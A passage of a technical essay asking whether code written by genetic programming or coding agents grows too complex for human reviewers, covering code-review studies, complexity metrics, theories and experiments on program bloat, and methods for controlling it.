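# Does automated code generation drift toward complexity that human reviewers cannot inspect?

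## What would it mean for generated code to become too complex to review?

Automated code generation is when software writes code instead of a programmer. In genetic programming, a technique from the late 1980s, a computer starts with random programs and breeds better ones by selection. More recently, language models have taken over much of the work, writing programs from a person's description of what they should do. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code by itself over many steps, often inside a codebase that people also work on.

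In the early 1990s, researchers who bred programs through simulated evolution noticed that the programs often kept getting longer after they had stopped getting better, an effect now known as bloat. If agents' code has the same tendency, it will become harder for people to check before it goes into use.

### How people review code

A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase first makes the change in a separate copy. On the hosting site GitHub, the programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the main version. Another programmer reviews the proposal as a diff, which shows the lines it adds and removes. The reviewer comments on particular lines and may ask for a new version. After the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main version.

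Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied this routine at Google through interviews, a survey and the logs of about 9 million changes. The median change touched 24 lines, and changes usually had a single reviewer. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week doing so. These figures suggest well under an hour per change, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate. The logs date from 2014 to 2016, before coding agents, and Google's changes were small by industry standards (the median at the telecoms firm Lucent was 263 lines), so the study probably shows reviewing under close to the easiest conditions.

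Code review is meant to keep code understandable as well as to find faults. The employee who introduced it at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. At Microsoft, Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that people gave defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews dealt with defects less than they expected. Of the 44 Google engineers who answered a survey about a recent change, two reported that a reviewer had found a bug. An approved change may therefore still contain faults. Reviewers need to understand the code for either purpose, and earlier studies had identified understanding it as a major hurdle.

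Here, code counts as inspectable if a competent reviewer can find its faults and predict its behaviour in the time available. The definition includes a time limit because an expert with a free year could inspect almost any program.

### How genetic programming breeds programs

In the standard form of genetic programming each program is a tree. The leaves are inputs and constants, and the inner nodes are operations on whatever hangs below them. The expression x + 1 is a tree of three nodes: a plus sign with x and 1 beneath it. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, set out the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

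1. The computer creates a population of random programs, normally at least 500.
2. It runs each program on a set of test inputs and gives it a score, called its fitness, for how close its outputs come to the right ones.
3. It selects parents. The commonest method is a tournament: the computer draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest of them, so a mediocre program can still win a weak draw.
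4. It makes children. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a randomly chosen branch with a branch from another parent. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Crossover typically produces 90% of the children or more.
5. The children form the next generation, and the computer returns to step 2 until some program is good enough or the generations run out, usually after ten to fifty.

Poli and colleagues describe a toy run that starts with four random programs and aims for the formula x² + x + 1. Each program's score is its total error at 21 points between −1 and 1, so lower is better. The four programs are (x + 1) − 0, with an error of 7.7; 1 + x·x, with 11.0; 2 + 0, with 17.98; and x·(−1 − (−2)), a roundabout way of writing x, with 28.7. Crossover then takes 1 + x·x and replaces one of its x's with the branch x + 1 from the best program. The child is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which equals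 x² + x + 1 and so has zero error, though real runs rarely find an exact solution this easily.

Three of those four starting programs subtract zero, add zero or multiply by one. These operations are ineffective code, which can be removed without changing the program's output. Fitness in this run depends only on outputs, so (x + 1) − 0 and x + 1 score the same, and selection does not favor the shorter one. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) gives an example closer to everyday software, a block of code inside an "if" whose condition is never true. Mutation can keep rewriting such a block for the whole run without changing the program's behavior.

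### Growth and bloat

The successful child in the toy run has seven nodes, two more than each parent, and solves a problem that neither parent solved. Poli and colleagues therefore distinguish growth from bloat, which they define as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Runs usually begin with small programs, and some of these have to grow before they can handle every test. If the child had been 1 + (x + 1)·x + 0, with the same error of zero, the last two nodes would have been bloat. Bloated programs take longer to run, are harder to interpret and may do worse on inputs outside the tests. Researchers have several competing theories about why evolution produces them.

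The same distinction between growth and bloat applies to code that wasn't evolved, with function in place of fitness. A codebase that doubles in size while doubling its features has grown rather than bloated. Calling it bloated requires showing that the extra code adds no function, which a line count alone can't establish. For example, a check for malformed input can look unnecessary because it is only needed when malformed input arrives.

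### Measuring size and complexity

The simplest measure is source lines of code, but the count depends on the tool. A current Microsoft tool, documented in *Code metrics values*, counts blank lines as source lines and reports executable operations separately. Duplication, another measure, is the share of a codebase's lines that repeat lines elsewhere in it. It matters for review because a fault in copied code needs fixing in every copy.

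Cyclomatic complexity measures branching. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) drew a program as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible move from one block to another. With e edges, n nodes and p separate routines, the complexity is e − n + 2p. A routine with a single if/else has four edges and four nodes, so its complexity is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For a single well-structured routine, the complexity also equals the number of conditions plus one, where a compound condition such as "A and B" counts as two.

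McCabe argued for cyclomatic complexity on the grounds that a program's length can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to test. A 50-line program made of 25 "if" statements in a row, for example, has 2²⁵ possible paths, about 33.5 million, and nobody will test more than a small fraction of them. Its cyclomatic complexity is 26, far above the limit of 10 that McCabe recommended and called "reasonable, but not magical".

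Here is a small function in Python that sets the price of a ticket at 5 for people under 18 or from 65 up, and at 10 for everyone else:

```python
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 18 or age >= 65:
        return 5
    return 10
```

It has four lines and two conditions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. The next version returns the same price for every age:

```python
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 0
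    if age < 18:
        price = 5
    elif age >= 65:
        price = 5
    elif age >= 18 and age < 65:
        price = 10
    else:
        price = 10
    if price == 0:
        price = 10
    return price
```

This one has 13 lines and five conditions, for a complexity of 6. Some of the extra code is ineffective. The condition in the final "if" is never true, the branch for ages 18 to 64 repeats what the "else" would do anyway, and only the final "if" needs the opening line. Deleting this code leaves eight lines and a complexity of 3. The result is still twice as long as the plain version but equally simple by McCabe's measure, because plain statements don't add to the count. Later figures are therefore more useful when they include both length and complexity, since either can rise without the other.

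Cyclomatic complexity also doesn't reflect how branches are arranged. *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, by Campbell, compares a function that adds up prime numbers, using a loop inside a loop, with one that looks up a word for a number. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Campbell's alternative, cognitive complexity, adds a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code and further points when breaks are nested, and it ignores shorthand that makes code easier to read. The prime-number function scores 7 and the lookup scores 1. This difference fits most programmers' intuition, but how well any of these scores predicts what people understand has to be tested empirically.

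The Maintainability Index rolls several measures into one number. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives this version, in which V is the Halstead volume (a count of the symbols in the code, weighted by how many different ones there are), C the cyclomatic complexity and L the lines of code:

MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171)

A higher index is meant to indicate more maintainable code, and Microsoft colours anything from 20 to 100 green. The weights come from a regression. Van Deursen (2014) recounts in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”* that two researchers had engineers at Hewlett-Packard rate some of the company's systems, each of 1,000 to 10,000 lines, and looked for the formula that best matched the ratings. Van Deursen's main complaint is that every component of the index tracks code size, and the arithmetic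 supports this. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index as much as adding about 49 decision points, even before counting the change in V. A fall in the index therefore mostly reflects longer code.

### The human baseline

Human-written code also has a reputation for decay. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied 21 releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system, and proposed what they called laws of program evolution. One holds that a system in use keeps changing until replacing it becomes cheaper. Another holds that the system's disorder increases "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". Lehman later reworded this as the law of increasing complexity.

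The evidence for that law was weak. Belady and Lehman measured complexity as the fraction of modules that programmers had handled for a release, and admitted that this was inadequate. Their growth data are more suggestive. Only three releases added more than about 400 modules. One was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought delays and disappointing performance, and one of them ended with the system being split.

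*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) tabulates nine studies of open-source projects. All nine support the laws of continuing change and continuing growth, but eight at least partly contradict the law of increasing complexity. Most of the eight didn't measure complexity. They found that growth did not slow down, whereas the theory predicts that rising complexity would slow it. The two that did measure complexity also contradicted the law. One of them found that average cyclomatic complexity fell in the Linux kernel, but this was because developers kept adding small functions, which can lower the average even if the most complex functions don't improve. The law is also hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any fall in complexity to work that somebody did to reduce it. So human codebases in use change and grow, and whether they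 get more tangled depends on upkeep. The fair comparison for an agent's codebase is therefore a project that people maintain, rather than a perfectly tidy one, which doesn't exist.

### Three claims and what would test them

"Too complex to review" can mean three different things, and each can be true without the others.

It can mean that generated code is larger or more complex than its task needs. To test this, researchers can give people and models the same task and tests, then compare their programs. The claim gains support if the generated programs are longer or have more branches and can be shortened without losing any function. If additional features and error handling explain the difference, the generated programs are larger because they do more. Human solutions also contain unnecessary code, so a model that matches them still writes more than the task needs. But human code is the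 relevant comparison because reviewers already cope with it.

A stronger claim is that the excess rises as agents repeatedly change the same code. Establishing that requires measuring one codebase after every change, recording what functionality each change added, and comparing the results with human projects. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must keep extending their own earlier code, has roughly this design and uses the histories of maintained Python repositories as the comparison. If an agent's code started out a third too long and was still a third too long after twenty changes, that would be evidence of excess size but against a drift. If human projects deteriorated just as fast under similar changes, the drift would be real but automation would not be its cause.

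The most important claim for safety is that people can no longer find the faults in the time they have. Measures of the code alone cannot settle this, because a long, repetitive file may be easy to check while McCabe's 50-line program is not. Passing tests cannot settle it either, because, as Belady and Lehman observed, tests can reveal faults but cannot demonstrate their absence. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which reviewers have a fixed time to find faults planted in human and generated code, or in early and late versions of an agent's codebase. Equal catch rates would be evidence against the claim, however ugly the code looked.

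Company records of review times, comments and later bug fixes are much easier to collect, but a reviewer can approve a diff without understanding it. These records also don't separate complexity from quantity. If agents submit ten times as many ordinary pull requests and reviewers have the same amount of time, they will miss more faults even though no single change is harder to read. Simpler code would do little to fix this; the team would need more review time or fewer changes.

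## Why do evolved programs grow without getting better?

In genetic programming, programs typically stay about the same size or shrink for a few generations before bloat begins. This pattern has persisted since the early systems. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reports that trees grew quickly after the first generation or two of 100-generation runs.

In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon measured how fast programs grew on two small problems, with ten runs of up to 600 generations on each and a cap of a million nodes per program. In the first problem, programs had to reproduce the curve x⁴ − x² at ten points. Nine of the ten populations bloated, and three runs hit the cap before they finished. Most generations contained no program better than the earlier ones, so nearly all of this growth was bloat. The program trees deepened by about 2.4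 levels per generation on average. Evolved trees tend toward the shapes of random trees, whose size rises roughly with the square of their depth, so steady deepening should make size rise with the square of the number of generations. The measured exponent reached 1.9 by generation 400, so doubling the number of generations nearly quadruples the size.

The second problem was the 6-multiplexer, a standard logic puzzle. A program receives six inputs, each 0 or 1. Two of them form an address that picks out one of the other four, and the program must output the value of that input. There are 64 combinations of inputs, so a perfect score is 64. Growth was slower here, with an exponent of about 1.5. Langdon attributes this to crossover having almost stopped changing what the very large trees did, which left few differences for selection to act on.

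### The size equation

Crossover itself does not add code on average. Suppose two parents have ten nodes each, and crossover replaces a four-node branch of the first with a seven-node branch from the second. The child has 13 nodes. The reverse cross replaces the second parent's seven-node branch with the first's four-node branch, and the child has seven nodes. Standard crossover chooses its cutting points by the same rule in both parents, so the two crosses are equally likely and the average child has ten nodes.

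Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee turned this observation into an equation for the mean program size μ in the next generation:

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t)

The sum runs over all program sizes ℓ, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that a parent selected in generation t has size ℓ. E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is just the average size of the selected parents, and nothing in it depends on what crossover does to them. Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

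E[μ(t+1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

Here Φ(ℓ, t) is the share of the current population that has size ℓ. The expected mean size can change only if selection picks some sizes more often or less often than their share.

If a third of the programs in a population have one node, a third have 10 and a third have 19, the mean size is 10 nodes. When selection doesn't depend on size, the expected mean in the next generation is also 10, because crossover moves branches between programs without changing the mean size on average. But if one-node programs are useless and never get selected, while the other two sizes do equally well, selection alone raises the expected mean to (10 + 19)/2 = 14.5, an increase of almost half in one generation.

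For this kind of crossover, then, the equation rules out any explanation in which breeding alone makes programs grow. A theory of bloat must explain why longer programs are selected more often than their share of the population, or shorter ones less often, which the equation itself doesn't explain. Langdon makes the same point in a conference tutorial using Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. The theorem gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. Applied to program size, it allows growth only while programs differ in fitness and the larger ones tend to be fitter.

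Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, tested the role of selection. Their programs steered a simulated ant along a twisting trail with 89 pieces of food. A program could move the ant, turn it and check for food ahead, and its fitness was the amount of food eaten. They compared runs in which fitness decided which programs became parents with runs in which it didn't, and found that selection by fitness was necessary for bloat, at least in this system. The experiment leaves open how size and selection are connected, which is what most of the disagreement has been about.

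### Spare code as protection

The oldest theory, which Langdon credits to Andrew Singleton, starts from the fact that crossover usually damages programs. Late in a run, almost any change in what a program does makes it worse, so the children that become parents are mostly the ones that behave exactly as their own parents did.

Suppose two programs have the same score and the same 20 nodes of effective code, but the second also carries 80 nodes of ineffective code. Crossover picks a node at random. It always hits effective code in the first program, but only one time in five in the second. If every such hit does damage, none of the first program's children keep its score and 80% of the second's do. The surviving children inherit the ineffective code, so they too are likely to have undamaged children, and the population fills up with longer programs. McPhee and Miller gave a general version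 of this explanation in 1995, known as the replication accuracy theory. It holds that a program succeeds if its offspring work the way it does, and that bloated programs are more likely to have such offspring.

Some kinds of ineffective code protect a program better than others. In 0·(x + 1), anything inside the brackets can change without affecting the result. The 0 in (x + 1) − 0 is also ineffective, but replacing it with x would change the result. Sean Luke used this difference to test the theory. Luke's system marked the code in which no change could affect the output and kept crossover out of it, so that having more of it offered no protection. The trees then contained much less code of that kind, but they kept growing, in some cases more than before, because the other kind of ineffective code increased. This is strong evidence against the narrow version of the theory, in which the first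 kind alone drives growth in trees. It doesn't rule out a broader version in which a big tree is safer because a random cut is less likely to hit something important.

In 2002, Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn published evidence that spare code protects programs from harmful changes during reproduction. They made reproduction riskier by adding mutations that alter a single node and leave the program's size unchanged. The programs grew more, as one would expect if spare code is valuable because reproduction is dangerous.

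### Removal bias

Soule and James Foster had already argued that protection from damage couldn't be the full explanation. They changed the rules of crossover so that a child entered the population only if it was strictly better than its parent, and otherwise the parent stayed. Growth almost stopped. When they also let in children that were exactly as good as their parents, the programs grew substantially again, though less than under standard crossover. Damaged children couldn't enter the population under either rule, so protection should have mattered little in both cases.

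Soule and Foster attributed the growth to an asymmetry between removing and inserting code. A child normally behaves like its parent only if the branch that crossover removes lies entirely inside ineffective code. Such code tends to sit near the leaves of the tree, where branches are small. The replacement branch can be any size, because code inserted there has no effect. For example, a cut inside an ineffective branch of five nodes can remove at most five, while the incoming branch might easily have a dozen. When all children are counted, the crosses that remove large branches offset this growth, as the size equation requires. But those crosses are the most likely to have removed something useful, and selection discards their children.

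Luke objected that the strict rule copied so many parents unaltered that evolution may have stalled, and a stalled population doesn't bloat. The objection has some merit, but the average fitness of Soule's populations still improved faster under the strict rule than with standard crossover, so they hadn't stalled in fitness, which matters most. Soule and Heckendorn later measured the asymmetry between removing and inserting branches. The larger the branch that crossover removed, the worse the child tended to do, while the size of the inserted branch was much less closely related to how the child did.

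### There are more long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli's own theory is about how many ways there are to write the same function, and it doesn't depend on how crossover works. With the leaves x, 0 and 1 and the operations +, − and ×, there is one way to write x as a tree with one node, five ways with three nodes (x + 0, 0 + x, x − 0, x × 1 and 1 × x), and 67 ways with five nodes.

Langdon argues that beyond some length, which depends on the problem, the proportion of programs that reach a given score hardly changes as programs get longer. The total number of programs rises roughly exponentially with length, so the number that reach that score does too. At some point in a run, improvements become rare. Selection removes programs worse than the best so far, and the search mostly finds new ones that are equally good. Far more of those are long than short, so a search with no preference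 about length will tend to find long ones. Langdon and Poli point out that this should apply to any search in which solutions can vary in length and the scoring doesn't change, whether or not it uses crossover.

The counting argument is sound, but it doesn't meet the size equation's condition on its own. If the same proportion of programs is fit at every length, fit programs are not longer on average than unfit ones, so selection by fitness won't favor length. The theory also needs to explain why children that keep their parents' score tend to come from longer programs. Langdon and Poli (1998) offer a partial explanation. They sampled ant programs at random and found that the links between programs of equal fitness became denser roughly in proportion to program length, which they call part of the cause of bloat. A longer program has more neighbors with the same score, so it can change in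 more ways without losing fitness. With that addition, the theory looks much more like protection than its original framing suggests.

Specialists have disagreed about how much weight to give the protection explanation. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, found it incomplete and attributed bloat mainly to how fitness is distributed among programs. Three years later, Soule and Heckendorn argued that the measurements of removed and inserted branches appeared to contradict that view and support protection and removal bias.

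Also in 2002, Wolfgang Banzhaf and Langdon tried to settle the matter with a simulation that had no trees. It represented each program by just three numbers, which were its fitness, the length of its effective code and the length of its ineffective code. The simulation produced the effects predicted by both protection and the counting theory, so the two causes can operate together, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence against the other. However, because the simulated programs had no depth or branches, the model can't show which cause is stronger in a real run.

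### Crossover bias

Stephen Dignum and Poli proposed a theory of program growth in 2007 that does not rely on ineffective code. Crossover does not change the average program size, but it changes the distribution of sizes, producing a large number of very small programs.

The seven-node program from the toy run, 1 + (x + 1)·x, has four leaves. If it is crossed with a copy of itself and crossover picks nodes at random, the whole of the first copy is replaced one time in seven. The replacement is a single leaf in four of seven cases, so about 8% of the children (4/49) are one-node programs such as x. Since the average has to stay at seven nodes, other children must be longer. Over many generations of crossover without selection, program sizes settle into a Lagrange distribution, with many very small programs and a long tail of large ones.

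One-node programs can't solve any problem of practical interest, so they don't become parents. The programs that do are larger than average, and the mean size rises, as it did from 10 to 14.5 in the example of the three sizes. Crossover produces many new tiny programs in the next generation, but those don't become parents either, and the mean rises again.

The crossover bias theory has the clearest mathematics of the four. It led to the unexpected prediction that a cap on program size would speed up growth early in a run, because the cap increases the number of very small programs. Experiments confirmed this. But bloat also occurs in ant runs that use only mutation, where there is no crossover to produce those small programs, so crossover bias can't explain all bloat.

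Luke's own theory is that programs grow because changes deeper in a tree tend to affect the score less. Large trees have deeper nodes, so more of their offspring survive. A deep cut also removes a small branch, which makes removal bias look like a special case of the depth effect. On this account, ineffective code is a by-product of growth, not its cause.

No theory of bloat has won general acceptance. The theories conflict most clearly over whether the type of breeding matters and over the role of ineffective code, which Singleton considers the cause of growth and Luke considers a side effect. Yet all of them depend on selection, and most also depend on the fact that a change is less likely to make a difference in a larger program. If this explanation is right, growth should stop once changes make no difference. Testing that prediction required letting a population bloat for far longer than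 researchers wanted to.

### A hundred thousand generations

The experiment in Langdon (2017), *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, was modeled on biologist Richard Lenski's work with bacteria, which had evolved for more than 60,000 generations. Langdon again used the 6-multiplexer, with a population of 500 programs, tournaments of seven, crossover for every child and no mutation. The runs continued after reaching a perfect score, until 10,000 generations had passed or a tree reached a million nodes. A second set of ten runs used populations of 50, had no size limit and lasted 100,000 generations. The largest tree in these runs had about 115 million nodes.

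In one typical run from the first set, generation 312 was the first in which all 500 programs had a perfect score. The trees kept growing for another 5,000 generations, until one of them hit the limit, but almost all the added code did nothing. The effective code hardly grew, averaging 497 nodes over the run. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 were effective. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the whole population lay within the same 721 positions around the root. Nearly every program shared 82 of those nodes.

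The trees also shrank at times, sometimes over many generations. When every tree has the same score, each tournament picks its winner at random, so the average size is as likely to fall as to rise. But some of the declines lasted too long to be explained by chance alone. Langdon suspected that a few smaller trees had emerged that were unusually good at surviving crossover, but found no hard evidence for this.

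A small number of broken children caused the growth in between. After generation 312, a third of generations had no broken children among their 500, 28% had one and 18% had two. Even one affects the average size. Each generation runs 1,000 tournaments, one for each parent of the 500 children. Each tournament has seven places, so a broken program enters about 14 and loses nearly all of them to programs that aren't broken. Broken programs also tend to be smaller than average, so their removal raised the average size a little each time. Over thousands of generations, this was enough to keep the population bloating.

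The theories can be checked against the same run, which produced 6,695 broken children whose parents both had perfect scores. Of these, 3,428 were smaller than the parent that supplied the root of the tree, 2,018 were larger and 1,249 were the same size, an imbalance that removal bias predicts. But Langdon found a much bigger effect in the parents, because 90% of those that supplied the root of a broken child were smaller than average. A tree's size before the cut mattered more than how much the cut removed, which favors the broad version of protection. The theoretical curve for tree sizes under crossover alone fitted the very small and very large trees reasonably well, but the population kept forming clusters of similar sizes that the curve doesn't allow for. Langdon attributes these clusters to the small amount of selection that remained.

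The experiment also suggests a limit to bloat. If a tree has s nodes and c of them form the effective core, a random cut hits the core with probability c/s. In a population of N programs, crossover therefore hits a core about N·c/s times per generation. Once trees have more than N·c nodes, that number falls below one, most generations contain no broken children, and nothing pushes size upward. For 500 programs with a core of 497 nodes, the threshold is about 250,000 nodes. Above that size, the average wanders at random. If it falls far enough, cuts start hitting the core again and growth resumes.

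For the populations of 50, the same formula gives about 25,000 nodes. All ten runs far exceeded this, with maximum tree sizes between 3.6 million and 115 million, but by the end their average sizes had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of those peaks. The median of the average sizes over all the runs was 42,507, less than twice the prediction, which is decent agreement for such a rough argument. The evidence is thin, though, because only two of the ten small populations ever solved the problem, and Langdon had to guess the size of the core from the larger populations. The limit is also too high to help in practice, since bloat in these runs tended to stop only after the programs were hundreds of times bigger than their functional part.

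### How nesting hides changes

Truly untouchable code was too rare to fully explain why crossover so seldom did damage. The other reason was that programs lose information as they compute. If a program adds two numbers and gets 8, you can't tell from the result whether they were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. Each operation takes in more information than it passes on, and a deeply nested value passes through many operations before it reaches the output.

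For the 6-multiplexer, Langdon measures this with entropy. If a node outputs 1 in a fraction p of the 64 test cases and 0 in the remaining fraction q, its entropy in bits is

S = −64 (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

An input is 1 in half of the cases, so its entropy is 64 bits, the maximum. When AND combines two different inputs, the result is 1 in only a quarter of the cases, and the entropy falls to 51.9 bits. A node's output can never have more entropy than what goes into it. After enough levels, the entropy can reach zero. The node then gives the same answer in every case, and nothing beneath it affects the result. Combining an input with its opposite reaches zero in fewer levels, because "A and not A" is always 0.

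In the large trees, these constants surrounded the effective core, and each had a huge branch of useless code below it. During the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of the children differed from their parents only in code under a constant. There were nearly 500 such children per generation, and on average about two of them were broken. About two children per generation had changes anywhere else, and on average 0.8 of them were broken. A change outside the code under the constants was therefore around a hundred times as likely to do harm.

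Logic is a rather special case because each value is only 0 or 1 and so can carry little information. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, looked for the same effect in exact whole-number arithmetic. The programs had to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two). They could add, subtract, multiply and look up their own earlier answers, with a default value if the look-up failed. In each of ten runs, Langdon bred a population of 50,000 for 1,000 generations and kept one program tree. The trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five of the ten got all 20 numbers right.

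Langdon then interfered with the trees as they ran, replacing the value at one node with a random 32-bit integer and checking whether the final answer changed. He repeated this at every node of all ten trees for each of the 20 test cases, 9,743,720 times in total. The answer stayed the same in 99.7% of cases. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost the same results. Among the cases where the effect of the added 1 disappeared at the same node in all 20 tests, a fifth ended at a multiplication by zero. The others ended at a look-up, usually one that returned its default value with or without the interference. Neither obstacle depends on the size of the error, which explains why small and large errors had similar effects.

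Depth mattered most. The number of remaining disturbances fell by 18% to 28% with each level up the tree, so 14 to 23 levels were enough to reduce it a hundredfold. About 7.5% of the nodes could affect any of the answers in the shallowest tree, which had 33 levels, compared with fewer than 0.3% in the seven deepest trees, which had at least 360.

### What this means for testing large programs

Langdon calls this fading of errors a "two edged sword". It makes a program robust, since many small faults never do any harm. But a test normally checks only the final output, so if a wrong value fades before reaching the output, the test passes and the fault stays in the program. A different input may expose the fault later, when a customer is using the software.

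Langdon suggests checking values closer to where they arise, with no more than five to seven levels of nesting between a possible fault and the check. Checks would seem to need to be even closer than that, because at the measured rates only 19% to 37% of disturbances would survive five levels, and half would be gone within two to four. A passing test on the output of a deep program is therefore poor evidence about operations far below the output, though it is good evidence about those near it.

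The figure of 99.7% overstates the danger for ordinary software, though. Much of the code in these trees was bloat, and interfering with bloat doesn't hide a fault in anything the program needs. The trees were also hundreds of levels deep, with a single output and no side effects, while most software writes to files, databases and screens as it runs, and an error can become visible in any of them. Still, the pattern appears in code that people wrote. In a collection of 386 real bugs from six Java projects, faults that corrupted a value without affecting the result were negligible when tests ran one method at a time, but considerably more common when tests fed inputs to the whole system.

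## How is growth in evolved programs prevented or undone?

In Langdon's long runs, bloat tended to stop only once programs were hundreds of times bigger than their functional part. People who use genetic programming in practice can't wait that long, so they intervene earlier. They can reject oversized children, change how programs breed, make size count against a program in selection, or let programs bloat and shrink them afterwards.

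### Limits on size and depth

The simplest control is a hard limit on the number of nodes or levels in a program. John Koza, who popularized genetic programming, used such limits. If a child program exceeds the limit, the computer discards it and copies one of its parents into the next generation.

This copying has the side effect of favoring programs close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 nodes and two parents have the same score, one with 95 nodes and the other with 30. Many of the larger parent's children exceed the limit, so the computer often copies that parent unaltered, which preserves its score. The smaller parent's children nearly always fit and are kept, but late in a run crossover damages most of them. Being near the limit therefore protects a program much as ineffective code does, and the population comes to consist mostly of programs near the limit. Under a depth limit,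 these are bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth. Under a size limit, they are stringy trees that approach the maximum number of nodes.

One fix is to admit the oversized child with a fitness of zero, so that it never becomes a parent. Another is to discard it and try again with new cutting points or new parents. Both still require someone to choose a limit. A rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50% to 200%, but that size is hard to estimate for an unsolved problem. A generous limit may do little to restrict growth. For example, a common limit of 17 levels allows a full tree of two-input operators to have 131,071 nodes.

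Dynamic limits reduce the guesswork. As Silva (2011) explains in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, the limit starts low, usually at the maximum depth of the initial random trees. The computer raises it only to admit a child that is the best program found so far. In a "heavy" variant, the limit also falls when a shallower program becomes the best. In Silva's thesis, *Controlling Bloat* (2008), both dynamic limits and a shared budget of nodes for the whole population controlled bloat, but dynamic limits were more efficient across the problems studied.

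### Changing how programs breed

Standard crossover can replace a branch of three nodes with one of thirty. Size-fair crossover limits how much bigger the replacement can be than the branch it replaces, which counters the asymmetry behind removal bias.

Some mutations shrink programs directly. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller branch from inside it. It can reduce (x + 1) − 0 to x + 1, which gives the same output with two fewer nodes. Shrink mutation replaces a random branch with a single leaf. It could turn 1 + (x + 1)·x, the perfect solution in the toy run, into 1 + x·x, which has an error of 11. Neither mutation tests whether code is useful before removing it, so both remove useful code as well as useless code.

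A gentler method, called prune and plant, replaces a branch of a program with a leaf and adds the branch to the population as a separate program, so the code isn't lost. In *Bloat Control Operators and Diversity in Genetic Programming*, Alfaro-Cid and colleagues (2010) compared it with several other controls on four problems. Prune and plant substantially reduced the average tree size on all four while maintaining the fitness of the final solutions.

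These methods can offset growth, but they don't remove its cause. According to the size equation, growth under standard crossover comes from selection, which the next group of controls changes directly.

### Making size count in selection

Parsimony pressure is any rule that makes larger programs less likely to be selected. The best-known version subtracts a penalty from each program's fitness:

selection score = f − c·ℓ

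Here f is the fitness, ℓ the size in nodes and c a constant called the parsimony coefficient. The computer still uses the original fitness to recognize a solution.

Take a population of three programs with sizes of 10, 20 and 30 nodes and fitnesses of 5, 6 and 10, where higher is better. The mean size is 20. Under fitness-proportionate selection, each program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total score. By the size equation, the expected mean size in the next generation is the average size of the selected parents. It depends on c as follows:

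| c | Selection scores | Expected mean size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 6, 10 | 22.4 |
| 0.1 | 4, 4, 7 | 22.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5, 1, 2.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 2, 0, 1 | 16.7 |

A coefficient of 0.1 barely slows growth. At 0.3, the worst program is twice as likely to become a parent as the best one, and above about 0.33 only the ten-node program has a positive score. If selection continues this way for several generations, the population collapses into tiny programs that solve nothing. The range of useful coefficients is narrow here, and good values depend heavily on the problem, the available operators and other settings.

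Such collapses may explain parsimony pressure's mixed reputation. In many cases it made genetic programming perform worse on average. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, found that some failed populations pulled the averages down, while others performed well under the size penalty. A user who can do several runs and keep the best may therefore lose less performance than the average suggests.

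Lexicographic parsimony pressure, as Lissovoi and Oliveto describe it, selects the smaller of two programs when their fitness is equal and otherwise ignores size, so it needs no coefficient. For example, it would select x + 1 over (x + 1) − 0. In Langdon's 6-multiplexer runs, where entire populations reached a perfect score, it would have decided every tournament between perfect programs by size. It should have much less effect when fitness is a finely graded error, because exact ties are rare and a program with even slightly lower error wins however long it is.

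Pareto selection treats fitness and size as separate goals. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. None of the three programs in the example dominates another, because each larger one is also fitter. The 30-node program would dominate a fourth program with 40 nodes and a fitness of 10. No one has to decide how many nodes a point of fitness is worth, but the method also protects useless small programs, because only a fitter one-node program can dominate a one-node program.

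The Tarpeian method, which Poli introduced in 2003, sets the fitness of randomly chosen longer-than-average programs to zero. In the three-program example, only the 30-node program is long enough to be chosen, and zeroing its fitness about a third of the time would hold the expected mean size at 20. The method saves time because the computer doesn't have to run the programs it rejects, but in this example the program it sometimes rejects is also the best one.

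### Calculating the right penalty

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, used the size equation to calculate the coefficient, so nobody has to guess it. The derivation is short for fitness-proportionate selection. A program with fitness f is selected in proportion to f, so the average size of the selected parents is the mean of ℓ·f divided by the mean fitness f̄. Subtracting the current mean size ℓ̄ gives the expected change:

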